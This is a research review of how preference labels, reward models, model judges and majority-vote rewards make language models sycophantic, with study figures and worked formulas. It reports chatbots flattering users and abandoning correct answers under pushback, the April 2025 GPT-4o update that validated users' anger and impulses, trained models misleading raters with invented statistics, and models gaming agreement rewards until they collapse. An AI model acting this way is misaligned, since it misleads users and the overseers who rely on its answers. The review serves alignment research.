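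The researchers then trained copies of a small chatbot, Llama 3.2 3B, on the scores of a judge that used these rubrics, and other copies on the scores of a judge whose rubrics emphasised the opposite values. After 1,000 steps of training, the first group agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test prompts and the second on 36.9%. The first group's rate was higher for all 20 values, and the overall gap grew during training from 0.3 percentage points to almost 3.

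The researchers had looked for values likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, so these were not typical. When they repeated the experiment with 20 values picked at random, the differences went in both directions. The experiment shows that a well-meant rubric can have this effect, but not how often rubrics do.

A chatbot's sycophancy can depend heavily on its prompt as well as on the labels used in its training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models by placing a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question, without changing the models' parameters. Inappropriate agreement rose by 7.0 points on average, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else had little effect. The users were synthetic and expressed their preferences more plainly than most real people do, so the effect in everyday use is probably smaller.

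### Gentle wording or bad advice?

Many requests for personal advice contain no claim that a grader could mark as true or false. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) study whether chatbots protect a user's "face", a sociologist's term for the self-image a person wants to maintain in front of others. In one example, a user couldn't find a bin in a park, left bags of rubbish on a tree branch and asked whether this was wrong. The human answer was yes, while GPT-4o called the user's intention to clean up "commendable".

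Cheng and colleagues tested eight chatbots and found that they protected users' self-image far more often than people did. The chatbots offered emotional validation in 76% of answers, compared with 22% for people, and used hedged or indirect language in 87%, compared with 20%.

To see whether preference data might encourage this, the researchers compared preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 advice requests from three datasets. Preferred answers offered more emotional validation and used more indirect language. But they were no more likely to accept a questionable assumption in the user's request, or to suggest only ways of coping when the situation called for action.

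Cheng and colleagues classify the first two behaviours as matters of expression and the other two as matters of substance. On this evidence, the labels favour gentle wording more clearly than they favour bad advice. A rater who prefers an answer that starts with "It's completely understandable to feel anxious" isn't necessarily making a mistake if the advice that follows is sound. Raters may also have preferred those answers for other reasons, such as length or completeness. One of the three datasets, UltraFeedback, contains GPT-4's preferences instead of people's.

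A later version of the study covers four datasets. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, it found significantly more social sycophancy in preferred answers than in rejected ones, but the differences were small.

### Adding flattery to the same answer

It is hard to tell from ordinary preference data whether raters like agreement for its own sake, because two answers usually differ in many ways at once. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) created pairs of answers that differ mainly in one of five features: length, list-like structure, jargon, vagueness or sycophancy.

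To study sycophancy, the researchers started with 100 questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" GPT-4o answered each question, then rewrote its answer to be more agreeable by validating the user's perspective and echoing their language. It then rewrote the agreeable version to remove those changes. The researchers compared only the two rewrites, so any side effects of rewriting, such as smoother prose, should appear in both.

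Three people judged each pair. The researchers also tested four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the Skywork preference collection, and three language models as judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

People chose the more agreeable version about 50% of the time, and the reward models chose it at a similar or slightly lower rate. The model judges chose it about 75–85% of the time, so a developer who replaces human raters with model judges could introduce a preference for flattery that people don't share.

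The reward models' choices still differed from the human majority's on 40.6% of the sycophancy pairs. This can happen even when the overall rates match, because a reward model and a group of people can each choose the agreeable answer half the time but on different questions.

The human judgments on these pairs may be too noisy for that figure to mean much. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured agreement between raters by counting a unanimous vote as 100% and a two-to-one vote as 67%. After they dropped ties and three-way splits, average agreement on the sycophancy pairs was 74.1%, close to the 75% that three people tossing coins would average. The raters seem to have had no shared view about which version was better, and any model would disagree with random votes about half the time.

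### Can a reward model want what its raters don't?

For some of the other features, the reward models' preferences differed from people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured how having more of a feature than the rival answer correlated with being chosen. Averaged over all five features, the correlation was −0.12 for human choices and +0.36 for a strong reward model's choices. People mildly disliked the added features, while the reward model clearly favoured them. Random errors in human votes would pull the human correlation towards zero, but wouldn't explain the opposite signs.

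A reward model can learn such a preference because useful and useless features often occur together. In 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data, when only one of the two answers contained jargon, that answer was chosen 54.4% of the time. Perhaps the answers with jargon also tended to be better informed, and the raters wanted the information. The labels don't record that reason, so the reward model can learn to reward the jargon instead.

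Adding jargon to an answer without adding information should expose this mistake. The reward models chose the version with added jargon 47.5% of the time, while people chose it 20.9% of the time. The reward models also chose the longer, padded answer 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people.

The same could happen with agreement, especially if most users in a dataset are right. But the averages of −0.12 and +0.36 are not evidence of this, because they combine sycophancy with four other features. The reward models did not favour sycophancy itself more than people did.

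The added agreement in these pairs was also mild. GPT-4o was instructed not to be "over the top", and the questions concerned opinions rather than facts. A reward model could give no extra reward for a compliment about the user's taste in art and still favour a convincing defence of a false claim.

### A remedy with no clear target

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models with more training. They took pairs in which neither answer showed a particular bias and had GPT-4o add the bias to the rejected answer. They then trained the reward model to score the original chosen answer above this altered one.

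Bharadwaj and colleagues report that, across the five features, reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average difference between how often reward models and people chose the altered answers fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

After the extra training, the reward models' disagreement with people fell most for vagueness and jargon, by 22.7 and 17.0 percentage points. It fell by only 3.4 points for length, and rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The researchers attribute the rise to overcorrection, because the reward models had chosen the agreeable version slightly less often than people did before the extra training. With only 100 pairs, though, the 95% confidence interval for the sycophancy change runs from an 11-point fall to a 19-point rise, so the training may have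 had no effect on that disagreement.

The method assumes that the reward model scores a feature too highly, so developers should test for that first. Its training signal is also fairly weak. The altered answer is made from one that raters had already rejected, so a reward model can often get the new example right without taking the flattery into account. Flattery still appears more often in rejected answers than in preferred ones, so the reward model may gradually learn to score it lower.

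### How far do the studies disagree?

Two analyses of HH-RLHF found similar effects but interpreted them differently. In the regression by Sharma and colleagues, the strongest features raised an answer's chance of winning to about 56%, with the other features held constant. In the later study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the comparisons that weren't tied, with nothing else held constant. Sharma and colleagues presented their result as a likely cause of sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated valid claims from invalid ones and found that much of the preference was for agreeing with people who were right.

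The choice of grader also affects how common the tendency appears. GPT-4 compared two answers directly, so it could detect slight differences in how far they matched the user's views. Gemini rated each answer on a seven-point scale, so two slightly different answers could get the same score and count as a tie.

Raters in two of the three datasets modestly favour agreement with the user. In Chatbot Arena the preference extends strongly to invalid moral claims, whereas in Community Alignment it slightly reverses. These results don't show that human raters generally prefer flattery, and developers can't assume that a finding about one dataset applies to another.

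Some reward models favour agreement in a substantial minority of cases. The Claude 2 reward model often scored a sycophantic answer above a truthful one when the misconception was hard, and Shapira and colleagues found that reward models favoured agreement on roughly 30–40% of their prompts. In both studies, though, reward models usually favoured a proper correction.

Training results are also consistent with labels that favour agreement modestly and unevenly. *Don't Blame The Preferences* tested three families of open models on three sycophancy benchmarks and found that preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

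None of these results measure consensus bias. The largest gap is for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, which are users' judgments of other people and social situations, such as whether a landlord deserves a campaign of fake reviews. Most people have never heard of the people being judged, so there is usually no popular belief for the raters to follow. This gap is therefore better evidence of sycophancy than Sharma and colleagues' results on misconceptions, some of which the raters may have believed themselves.

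## What happens to models trained on these rewards?

At least one widely used chatbot became much more sycophantic after its developer changed its training, including the rewards. Researchers don't know whether this kind of training also makes chatbots repeat popular falsehoods, partly because the usual tests of sycophancy leave out the questions that would reveal it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

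On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

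OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second, dated 2 May, says the update combined several changes, including new ways of using people's feedback, the chatbot's memory of its users, and fresher data. One change was an extra reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

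Each change had looked beneficial on its own. To see how that could happen, take a made-up example in which the primary reward scores agreeing answers 0.3 points below correcting ones, and each of three changes raises the score of agreeing answers by 0.12 points. With a KL coefficient of 0.2 and a starting model that agrees half the time, the best policy would agree 18% of the time with none of the changes, 29% with any one of them, and 57% with all three.

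A test for sycophancy might have caught this, but OpenAI's pre-release checks didn't include one. Its automated tests generally looked good. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI decided to trust the users. The user trial was unlikely to reveal the problem, because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a model that had learned to win thumbs-ups by agreeing with people would have looked like an improvement.

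The episode shows that a change in rewards can contribute to a large shift in a deployed chatbot's behaviour without the developer noticing, but it doesn't establish that the thumbs data caused the shift. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the problem. Neither account describes retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would be the obvious test.

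Thumbs ratings also differ from preference labels in that they apply to a single answer and come from the person who wrote the prompt. The author-coupling conjecture predicts that feedback from such people will favour agreement more than feedback from strangers. The episode fits that prediction, but OpenAI had no group of strangers for comparison. The primary signal apparently discouraged sycophancy, much as the public reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested favoured correction on most prompts. OpenAI does not say how it produced the primary signal.

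### Do models learn to look right?

If raters can't tell a correct answer from a plausible one, training on their judgments might teach a model to be plausible. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with paid raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, raters read a model's argument for one of two answers to a question about a long passage, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other, they had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own test cases.

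The researchers compared each model before and after reinforcement learning. The table shows how often raters accepted a wrong answer, and includes only questions that both versions got wrong.

| Task | Source of the reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Reading | Reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
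| Programming | Whether the program passed two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Raters approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' answers after training, although the answers were barely more accurate. The raters tried at least as hard as before, using the full three minutes on the reading task both times and spending slightly longer on the programs. The trained models became better at defending their mistakes. One supported a wrong answer with invented statistics, which a rater cited as the reason for agreeing. Their programs became harder to read but passed the simple tests that raters tended to write.

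Other researchers who had planned to build on this work later examined the code and concluded that bugs could explain much of the result. In the reading task, the model under training received only the beginning of each passage, which they estimated left out information needed to answer the question in about 88% of cases. The reward model didn't receive the passage at all. Neither model was likely to learn to favour correct answers, so the model under training could raise its reward only by sounding convincing. When they ran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, in about 98% of its answers.

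They then repeated the reading experiment that used Chatbot Arena votes, with the full passage, a newer language model and revised prompts. Accuracy rose from about 49% to 72%, whereas in the original setup it had fallen slightly as the reward went up. When they kept the newer model and prompts but returned to the shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance and no longer fell. So the missing text explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but it doesn't fully explain why the original model got worse.

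Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the rewards were part of the design. They argued that a real rater with three minutes can't check a long article either, and that many developers shorten texts to save computing power. They also pointed out that they had never instructed or trained the model to deceive anyone. The critics answered that the paper had not mentioned these limits and had called its training procedure standard.

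The critics did not repeat the human part of the study, the other reading experiment, or the programming experiment. The raters did accept more wrong answers from the trained models, so the dispute is about how often ordinary training would produce such models. The one experiment that the critics repaired suggests that it need not do so when both the model and the reward model have access to the evidence.

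The study also provides little evidence about consensus bias, because the raters judged questions about unfamiliar passages, on which there was no popular belief to follow.

### Who supplies the rewards now?

Human comparisons are now only one of several sources of reward, and some developers don't use them at the preference stage. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it used signals for whether answers were correct, helpful, safe, in line with its written rules for the model's behaviour, and liked by users. It did not say how much weight each signal had.

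The developers of open models publish more detail. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, describe the 260,000 pairs of answers used for the DPO stage of OLMo 3's 7-billion-parameter Instruct model:

- For 125,000 pairs, nobody judged the answers at all. A large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every preferred answer and a very small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected answer. This method, called *delta learning*, assumes that the larger model's answer is usually better.
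- For another 125,000 pairs, GPT-4.1 acted as the judge of answers from a pool of 23 open models.
- The remaining 10,000 pairs were synthetic conversations of several turns.

Tülu 3 also used a GPT judge for its preference pairs. Both models were then trained further using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which depend on checks such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right.

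Replacing human raters did not prevent sycophancy. Blank and colleagues put factual questions to OLMo 3, then objected to its correct answers in 11 ways, such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". The model gave up 12% of its correct answers before DPO and 32% afterwards.

Most of the rise came from the delta-learning pairs. The large Qwen model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one, and OLMo 3 seems to have learned this difference along with the difference in quality. When the researchers swapped the labels so that the small model's answers were preferred, the trained model gave in only 0.6% of the time. Across 15 pairs of models, the ratio of the two models' rates of giving in explained about three-quarters of the variation in how sycophantic the trained model became.

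Reading the data would not have revealed the problem. Only 11 of the conversations involved a user correcting a fact, and the preferred answer did not give in to a false objection in any of them. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) tried removing 30,000 pairs that a detector had linked to sycophancy, but the trained model was only slightly less sycophantic.

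A popular misconception might spread in the same way if the model that writes the preferred answers repeats it more often than the model that writes the rejected ones. It could just as easily become less common, because larger models have often learned more corrections. Blank and colleagues tested only whether models changed their answers in response to objections.

Written rubrics have their own risks. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a rubric for a value like social harmony can make a judge reward agreement. Human preferences may also still reach open models indirectly, because GPT-4.1 and other models that judge or write the training data have usually had preference training themselves.

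### How much of the sycophancy comes from preference training?

In 2022, Perez and colleagues reported that large language models tended to agree with a user's stated opinion before any preference training. In a typical test question, a user describes their background and beliefs, then asks the model to choose between two positions. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2022 study found that training on human feedback neither increased nor removed this tendency. Larger models agreed more often.

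Later results were mixed. Yao and colleagues report that *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) found the same tendency in base versions of PaLM, a family of Google models, with 62 billion or more parameters. But when someone ran one of the original tests on OpenAI's base models, those models showed little or no sycophancy, while some later models trained to follow instructions showed a lot. The PaLM study also found that instruction-tuned models would endorse a false sum if the user did, even though they could tell it was false when the user gave no opinion. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of research on testing models, concludes that how sycophancy changes with model size depends on the setting.

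*Don't Blame The Preferences* gives scores for three small open models on its three tests after each stage of training. The opinion test uses the 2022 questions, and a neutral model would score 50% on it.

| Test | Model | Base | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Abandons correct answers | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
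| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Echoes opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Protects self-image | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training began. Three of the four increases during preference training occurred in OLMo 3, the model trained on delta-learning pairs, which suggests that the source of the pairs matters more than preference training itself. OLMo 3's largest late increase, from 81.8% to 93.5% on opinions, came during the final stage, which used verifiable rewards. Training with such rewards evidently doesn't guarantee a less sycophantic model, at least on opinion questions that have no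 checkable answer.

These figures don't fully rule out human preferences as a cause of sycophancy. Much of the fine-tuning data came from larger commercial models that had already had preference training, so the fine-tuned models could have learned some of their sycophancy from them. The results also depend heavily on the test. *Don't Blame The Preferences* found that the share of correct answers OLMo 3 abandoned rose by only 3.3 points after DPO, while Blank and colleagues found a rise of 20 points using different questions and blunter objections.

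### Giving way to a hint and giving way to an objection

Yao and colleagues think researchers have disagreed because they were measuring two different behaviours. In one, the user suggests an answer in the same message as the question, while in the other, the user objects after the model has answered. They tested both in 13 versions of open models from five families, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

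They also separated how far a suggestion moves a model from how strongly the model initially favored its answer. Suppose a model favors the correct answer over a wrong one by 2 points of log-odds (88% to 12% if those are the only options). A hint that shifts the log-odds 1.5 points toward the wrong answer leaves the correct answer ahead, at 62%. If the initial lead had been only 1 point, the same hint would have changed the model's answer. A low rate of changed answers can therefore reflect high initial confidence rather than low sensitivity to the user's suggestions.

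Post-training multiplied the models' typical lead by 2 to 20, but changed their accuracy on most of the question sets by only a few points. The researchers point out that a larger lead makes wrong answers harder to change, as well as right ones. A user who suggests a correct but unfamiliar answer could therefore have more trouble getting the model to correct a popular misconception.

Every base model already responded to hints, and gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who was usually wrong. Later training mostly kept this order and, in most model families, strengthened it. Merely mentioning an option, as in "One of the listed options is B", had at least half the effect of a professor's endorsement. Some apparent deference to the user therefore comes merely from seeing an answer in the prompt.

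Models responded differently when the user objected to an answer. After the reply "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their correct answers, and every later version gave up more of them than its base model did. When the user instead named a wrong alternative, the trained models switched to it on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly. When the same sentence came before the question, they gave that wrong answer only 12% to 52% of the time.

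This seems to contradict the table, where base models abandoned 59% to 78% of their correct answers. But that test used a series of rebuttals with arguments and citations, and the base models' scores are less reliable because these models often write malformed replies in conversation.

Most of these open models are small. *Don't Blame The Preferences* acknowledges that its results may not hold for larger models or other model families, so it is uncertain whether they apply to the largest commercial chatbots.

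### Would these tests notice an unpopular truth?

The sycophancy scores above all depend on something the user says or wants, such as an opinion, an objection or a flattering view of themselves. None of them measures whether a model will state a correct minority view when nobody has raised the subject. A model could therefore get a perfect score and still repeat the common error that the Sahara is the largest desert on Earth.

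Tests of factual sycophancy also tend to exclude the most useful questions, those the model initially gets wrong. Blank and colleagues used 1,000 questions that every model in their study had answered correctly. Yao and colleagues measured sycophancy on questions that the model got right without help, and the rebuttal test in *Don't Blame The Preferences* counts only correct answers that a model later abandons. A model that starts by naming the Sahara has no correct answer to abandon, so the question doesn't count toward its score.

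The study by Yao and colleagues provides the closest thing to a suitable measurement, as a by-product. Before adding any hints, they tested each model on the plain questions from four datasets, including a multiple-choice version of *TruthfulQA*. Later training changed accuracy by up to 17 points on TruthfulQA, but by only a few points on the other three. Training can therefore substantially change how often a model picks a truth over a common falsehood, even when the user has expressed no view. However, picking the truth from a list is easier than volunteering it, and the comparison combines all the later training, so it can't isolate the effect of preference labels or a reward model.

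A better test would compare the public versions of OLMo 3 or Tülu 3 from before and after preference training. Researchers could ask each version open questions whose popular answers are wrong, collect many replies, and count how often it gives the correct answer. They could then ask the same questions in multiple-choice form to check whether it can identify the correct answer. If a model still picked the correct answer from a list after preference training but gave it less often in open replies, the training would have made it less likely to state unpopular truths even though it could still identify them.

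## What happens when agreement among a model's own answers is the reward?

Training a language model to give consistent answers usually makes it better at mathematics. But when its most common answer to a question is wrong, this training can make it stop giving a correct answer it sometimes gave before.

The model answers one question many times, often 64, and a program finds the most frequent answer. Samples that give this answer get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, so the method uses no human labels. Reinforcement learning then makes the rewarded answer more likely. Researchers call the most frequent answer the majority answer, even when far fewer than half the samples give it. They often train on the test questions, without looking at the solutions, and call this *test-time reinforcement learning*.

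In experiments of this kind, the reward is consensus by definition and most of the questions have known solutions, so researchers can measure what happens to correct answers that are in the minority. The experiments can't show how people's preferences affect a reward model.

### A geometry problem

Mehrish and Vascon (2026), in *CoRE*, describe a problem whose answer is the sum of two given angles, 35° and 40°. A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model answered it 64 times. Only 8 of the answers were the correct 75°, while 14 were 35°, which ignores one of the angles, and the other 42 were something else.

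To see what voting would do, we can use the formula for the best policy. Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos (2026), in *SIMIT*, show that if the majority answer starts with probability p, an exact update changes the probability q of any other answer to

q / (1 + p · (exp(1/β) − 1))

where β is the KL coefficient. The table treats the shares among the 64 samples as the model's true probabilities.

| | 35° (wrong) | 75° (correct) | Other answers |
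|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | 22% | 12.5% | 66% |
| Reward for the majority answer, β = 0.5 | 67% | 5% | 27% |
| Reward for the majority answer, β = 0.2 | 98% | 0.4% | 2% |
| Reward for the correct answer, β = 0.5 | 12% | 51% | 36% |

With β at 0.5, one update triples the wrong answer's share and cuts the correct answer's share by more than half. A reward based on the known solution would instead have made the correct answer, 75°, the most common.

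Kaya and colleagues prove that if a model trains on a single question and the reward uses the model's true probabilities, exact updates can never replace a wrong majority answer with the correct one. They also point out that repeating the update does no further damage if the penalty is always measured from the original model. If developers measured it from the latest model instead, a second update with β at 0.5 would bring the probability of answering 35° to 94% and of answering 75° to 1%. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) argues that continued training on majority rewards pushes the probability of the most likely answer towards 100%, whether or not it is right.

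A vote uses a limited number of samples, so the correct answer can sometimes win by luck. In a new set of 64 answers to the geometry problem, the correct answer, 75°, would get more votes than 35° about 8% of the time. Larger samples make such luck rarer. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that larger samples make the vote more stable but can't correct it when the model's most likely answer is wrong.

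### How early the winner emerges

The first few rounds of voting largely decide which answer wins. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, trained three models on multiple-choice questions and counted a question as decided once one option reached a probability of 95%. They kept training on some sets of questions after that, and the winning answer did not change for any of the 1,792 decided questions.

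If two answers start out almost equally common, random variation in the early samples can put either one ahead, and each round of rewards then widens the lead. In a simulation with ten options and two close leaders, the runner-up won 30% of the time. Its chances are better when the initial gap is small or each training step is large. A correct answer that starts in a close second place therefore has some chance of winning, but one that starts far behind has almost none. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same early period, when a minority of samples still give the correct answer before it disappears.

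### Correct answers that lose the vote

In *TRUER*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) compared how often a correct answer appeared among 32 samples with how often it won the vote. They found a gap in models already trained on majority rewards, which was especially large for Qwen3-1.7B on AMC23, a set of competition problems. At least one of the 32 answers was correct on 77.5% of the problems, but a single answer was correct only 56.1% of the time.

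A small gap can be a worse sign. After the same kind of training, Llama-3.1-8B gave a correct answer at least once in 32 attempts on 50.0% of the AMC23 problems, and its single answers were correct 49.5% of the time. The figures are close because the model had settled on one answer to nearly every problem, and on half of them it was wrong every time. The same model, when rewarded for matching the known solutions, reached 95.0% and 88.2%. It was therefore probably capable of solving many of the problems it always got wrong.

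Developers could overlook this loss if they monitored only reward accuracy, the share of samples rewarded correctly. In the geometry example, voting rewards 14 wrong answers and denies a reward to 8 correct ones, but it correctly gives nothing to the other 42 wrong answers. Reward accuracy is therefore 66% even though the chosen answer is wrong. Shen and colleagues checked one training run on a larger set of mathematics problems and found reward accuracy of 94.7% at the start and 94.2% at the end. By the end, 82% of the errors were rewards for wrong answers.

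### The same answer to every question

A model can also get a perfect agreement score by ignoring the question. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions, rewarding it for matching its own majority answer. Its performance improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps as it converged on a single output, which maximised agreement.

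*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports a similar collapse. The model wrote essentially random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every question. Its reward rose suddenly as its accuracy on other test questions fell.

Collapse can be hard to notice as it happens because rising agreement looks like progress. In *From the Inside Out* (2026), agreement among a model's answers rose much faster with majority rewards than with rewards for known solutions, but without a matching gain in accuracy.

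### Why voting usually helps

Results on mathematics are typically better than these failures. Mehrish and Vascon tested seven models on six sets of problems, and majority rewards raised accuracy by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Gains elsewhere can be much smaller. When Kaya and colleagues used majority rewards on 17 benchmarks involving images, scores rose by an average of only 0.6% relative to the original model's.

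The simplest explanation for the gains is that a model's most frequent answer is often right, because mistakes on a mathematics problem tend to produce many different answers while correct solutions produce the same one. Training then makes the model give its most frequent answer more reliably.

That can't be the whole explanation, because training can make a model more accurate than its original majority answers. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which a model's majority answers were correct on 66.4% of problems before training and 85.2% afterwards. After training, even the model's single answers were more accurate than its original majority answers.

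Wilson and colleagues explain this by noting that a model learns from a batch of questions at once, and all of them change the same parameters. In their measurements, a question's own reward accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to that question. One batch included 76 questions with wrong majority answers, and the update still moved the model towards the correct answer on 82% of them. The proof by Kaya and colleagues doesn't cover this case, because it concerns questions trained in isolation.

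Wrong labels do little harm if they push the model in unrelated directions. For B pushes of length 1, the combined push has length

√(B · (1 + (B − 1) · ρ))

where ρ is their average alignment (0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical). A hundred unrelated errors add up to a push of length 10, while a hundred identical ones add up to 100. Even an alignment of 0.05 gives about 24. Correct labels share a direction, because they all reward sound reasoning, so in a large batch they can overwhelm many unrelated errors.

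To test this, Wilson and colleagues flipped up to 30% of correct labels at random, and the overall direction of the update stayed the same. When they flipped the same share according to answer length, the direction was badly wrong. Learned reward models also gave less accurate updates than voting, because they favoured the same kind of response on every question.

Rahman and colleagues replaced some known solutions with the model's own most common wrong answer to each question, and their results support part of this account. Qwen models still improved at mathematics and science with up to 70% of the solutions replaced, but Llama models did noticeably worse once half were wrong. With majority rewards and no known solutions, only the mathematics-specialised models improved. Getting correct labels therefore seems to require a model that can already reason fairly well.

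### Corrections that recover minority answers

Mehrish and Vascon's method, CoRE, can choose a minority answer if the samples that give it resemble one another more closely than the majority's do. It links samples that give the same answer, and the links are stronger when the samples' reasoning is similarly worded and the model assigned them higher probability. Without the adjustment for probability, n samples can beat a larger group of m only if their average similarity is more than (m − 1)/(n − 1) times as high. For the geometry problem, that is 13/7, or about 1.86. The model was very slightly more confident in 75°, the correct answer, which lowers the requirement to about 1.5, and CoRE chose it. Using similarity alone or confidence alone still gave 35°.

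Such rescues were uncommon. On 128 problems, CoRE recovered 10 correct answers that had lost the vote and made the result worse on 4 others. In most of the 10 cases, the majority "answer" was empty or repetitive text, and weighting the votes by confidence was enough to recover the correct answer. The geometry problem was the only one where a fluent wrong answer won every simpler vote and CoRE still found the right one. Across all tests, CoRE improved on the untrained models by 21.7 points, and ordinary voting improved on them by 20.4.

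Rephrasing the question is another option. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), the accuracy of majority answers dropped sharply under ordinary voting but stayed stable when training combined original and rephrased questions. Rephrasing should help when an error depends on the wording, but it would probably do less for a misconception. A model that has wrongly learned that the Sahara is the largest desert is likely to give that answer however the question is phrased.

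A more direct remedy is to use information from outside the vote. Shen and colleagues trained a separate checking model on questions with known solutions, giving extra weight to wrong majority answers and correct minority answers. During later training on new questions, the checker assessed the most frequent answer and, if it rejected that, the second most frequent. If it rejected both, no answer was rewarded. On 92,160 answers from one run, this cut the number of incorrect reward decisions from 5,100 to 3,365. Rewards for wrong answers fell by 73%, although more correct answers went unrewarded. Final accuracy was higher than with ordinary voting in all nine comparisons.

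The closest test involving popular misconceptions uses a similar idea to choose answers rather than to train the model that writes them. *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (Kallem, 2026) trained a selector on questions with known answers to choose among three models' responses. The selector was 8.1 points more accurate than majority voting, averaged over small samples from four benchmarks, including *TruthfulQA*.

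Whether majority rewards help can also depend on a model's earlier training. Rahman and colleagues found that these rewards improved a small Llama model trained first on worked reasoning, but not one trained first on final solutions alone.

### What applies to human raters

Human labels have the same problem, since more labels from people who share a misconception won't correct it. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors as it relies less on independent evidence.

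It is less clear whether errors on different questions reinforce each other. Two common misconceptions, that the Sahara is the largest desert and that people use ten percent of their brains, concern unrelated facts. A reward model might learn them as isolated mistakes and still learn from thousands of other labels to favour the truth. But both claims sound familiar. If the reward model learns a general preference for familiar claims, both errors strengthen that preference, and a larger dataset won't remove it. Wilson and colleagues expect majority rewards to fail on widely held misconceptions, but their experiments used mathematics problems and did not test this.

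The runaway effect doesn't carry over so easily to reward models trained on human preferences. When the reward is agreement among a model's own answers, training changes the answers being counted, so a small lead for one answer in one round produces a larger lead in the next. People's labels in a fixed dataset don't change as the chatbot trains. Strong optimisation can still make their preferred answer much more common, but this doesn't add labels in its favour.

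A group of people may also know more than its most common answer suggests, because some raters have expert knowledge or can look up the answer. In contrast, 64 samples from one model all draw on the same parameters. Answering 35° is a slip that the model avoids in some attempts, but a misconception learned from thousands of documents may appear in nearly every attempt, leaving no correct minority to recover.

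## What reduces these biases, and at what cost?

Developers can weaken a reward model's preference for length, confident wording or agreement with the user, but this often has side effects. Consensus bias is harder to reduce, because penalizing popular falsehoods seems to require knowing which popular beliefs are false.

### Better-informed raters

The most obvious remedy is to use raters who know the correct answer. In the desert example, ordinary raters chose the Sahara answer 59% of the time, but those among them who knew it was wrong chose it only 10% of the time. If additional raters who knew it was wrong supplied a share e of the labels, the Sahara answer would win 0.59 × (1 − e) + 0.10 × e of the comparisons, which falls below half once e passes about 18%.

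Those raters have to be given questions in their own field, though, because a geographer may well believe that people use only ten percent of their brains. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which presents a large set of human preference labels, required relevant degrees for science and mathematics questions and work experience for programming questions. It had lower requirements for general questions, where many popular misconceptions would come up.

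Raters with different backgrounds can label quite differently. According to *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, while OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. These figures are old and come from different tasks, and they don't show which raters were right.

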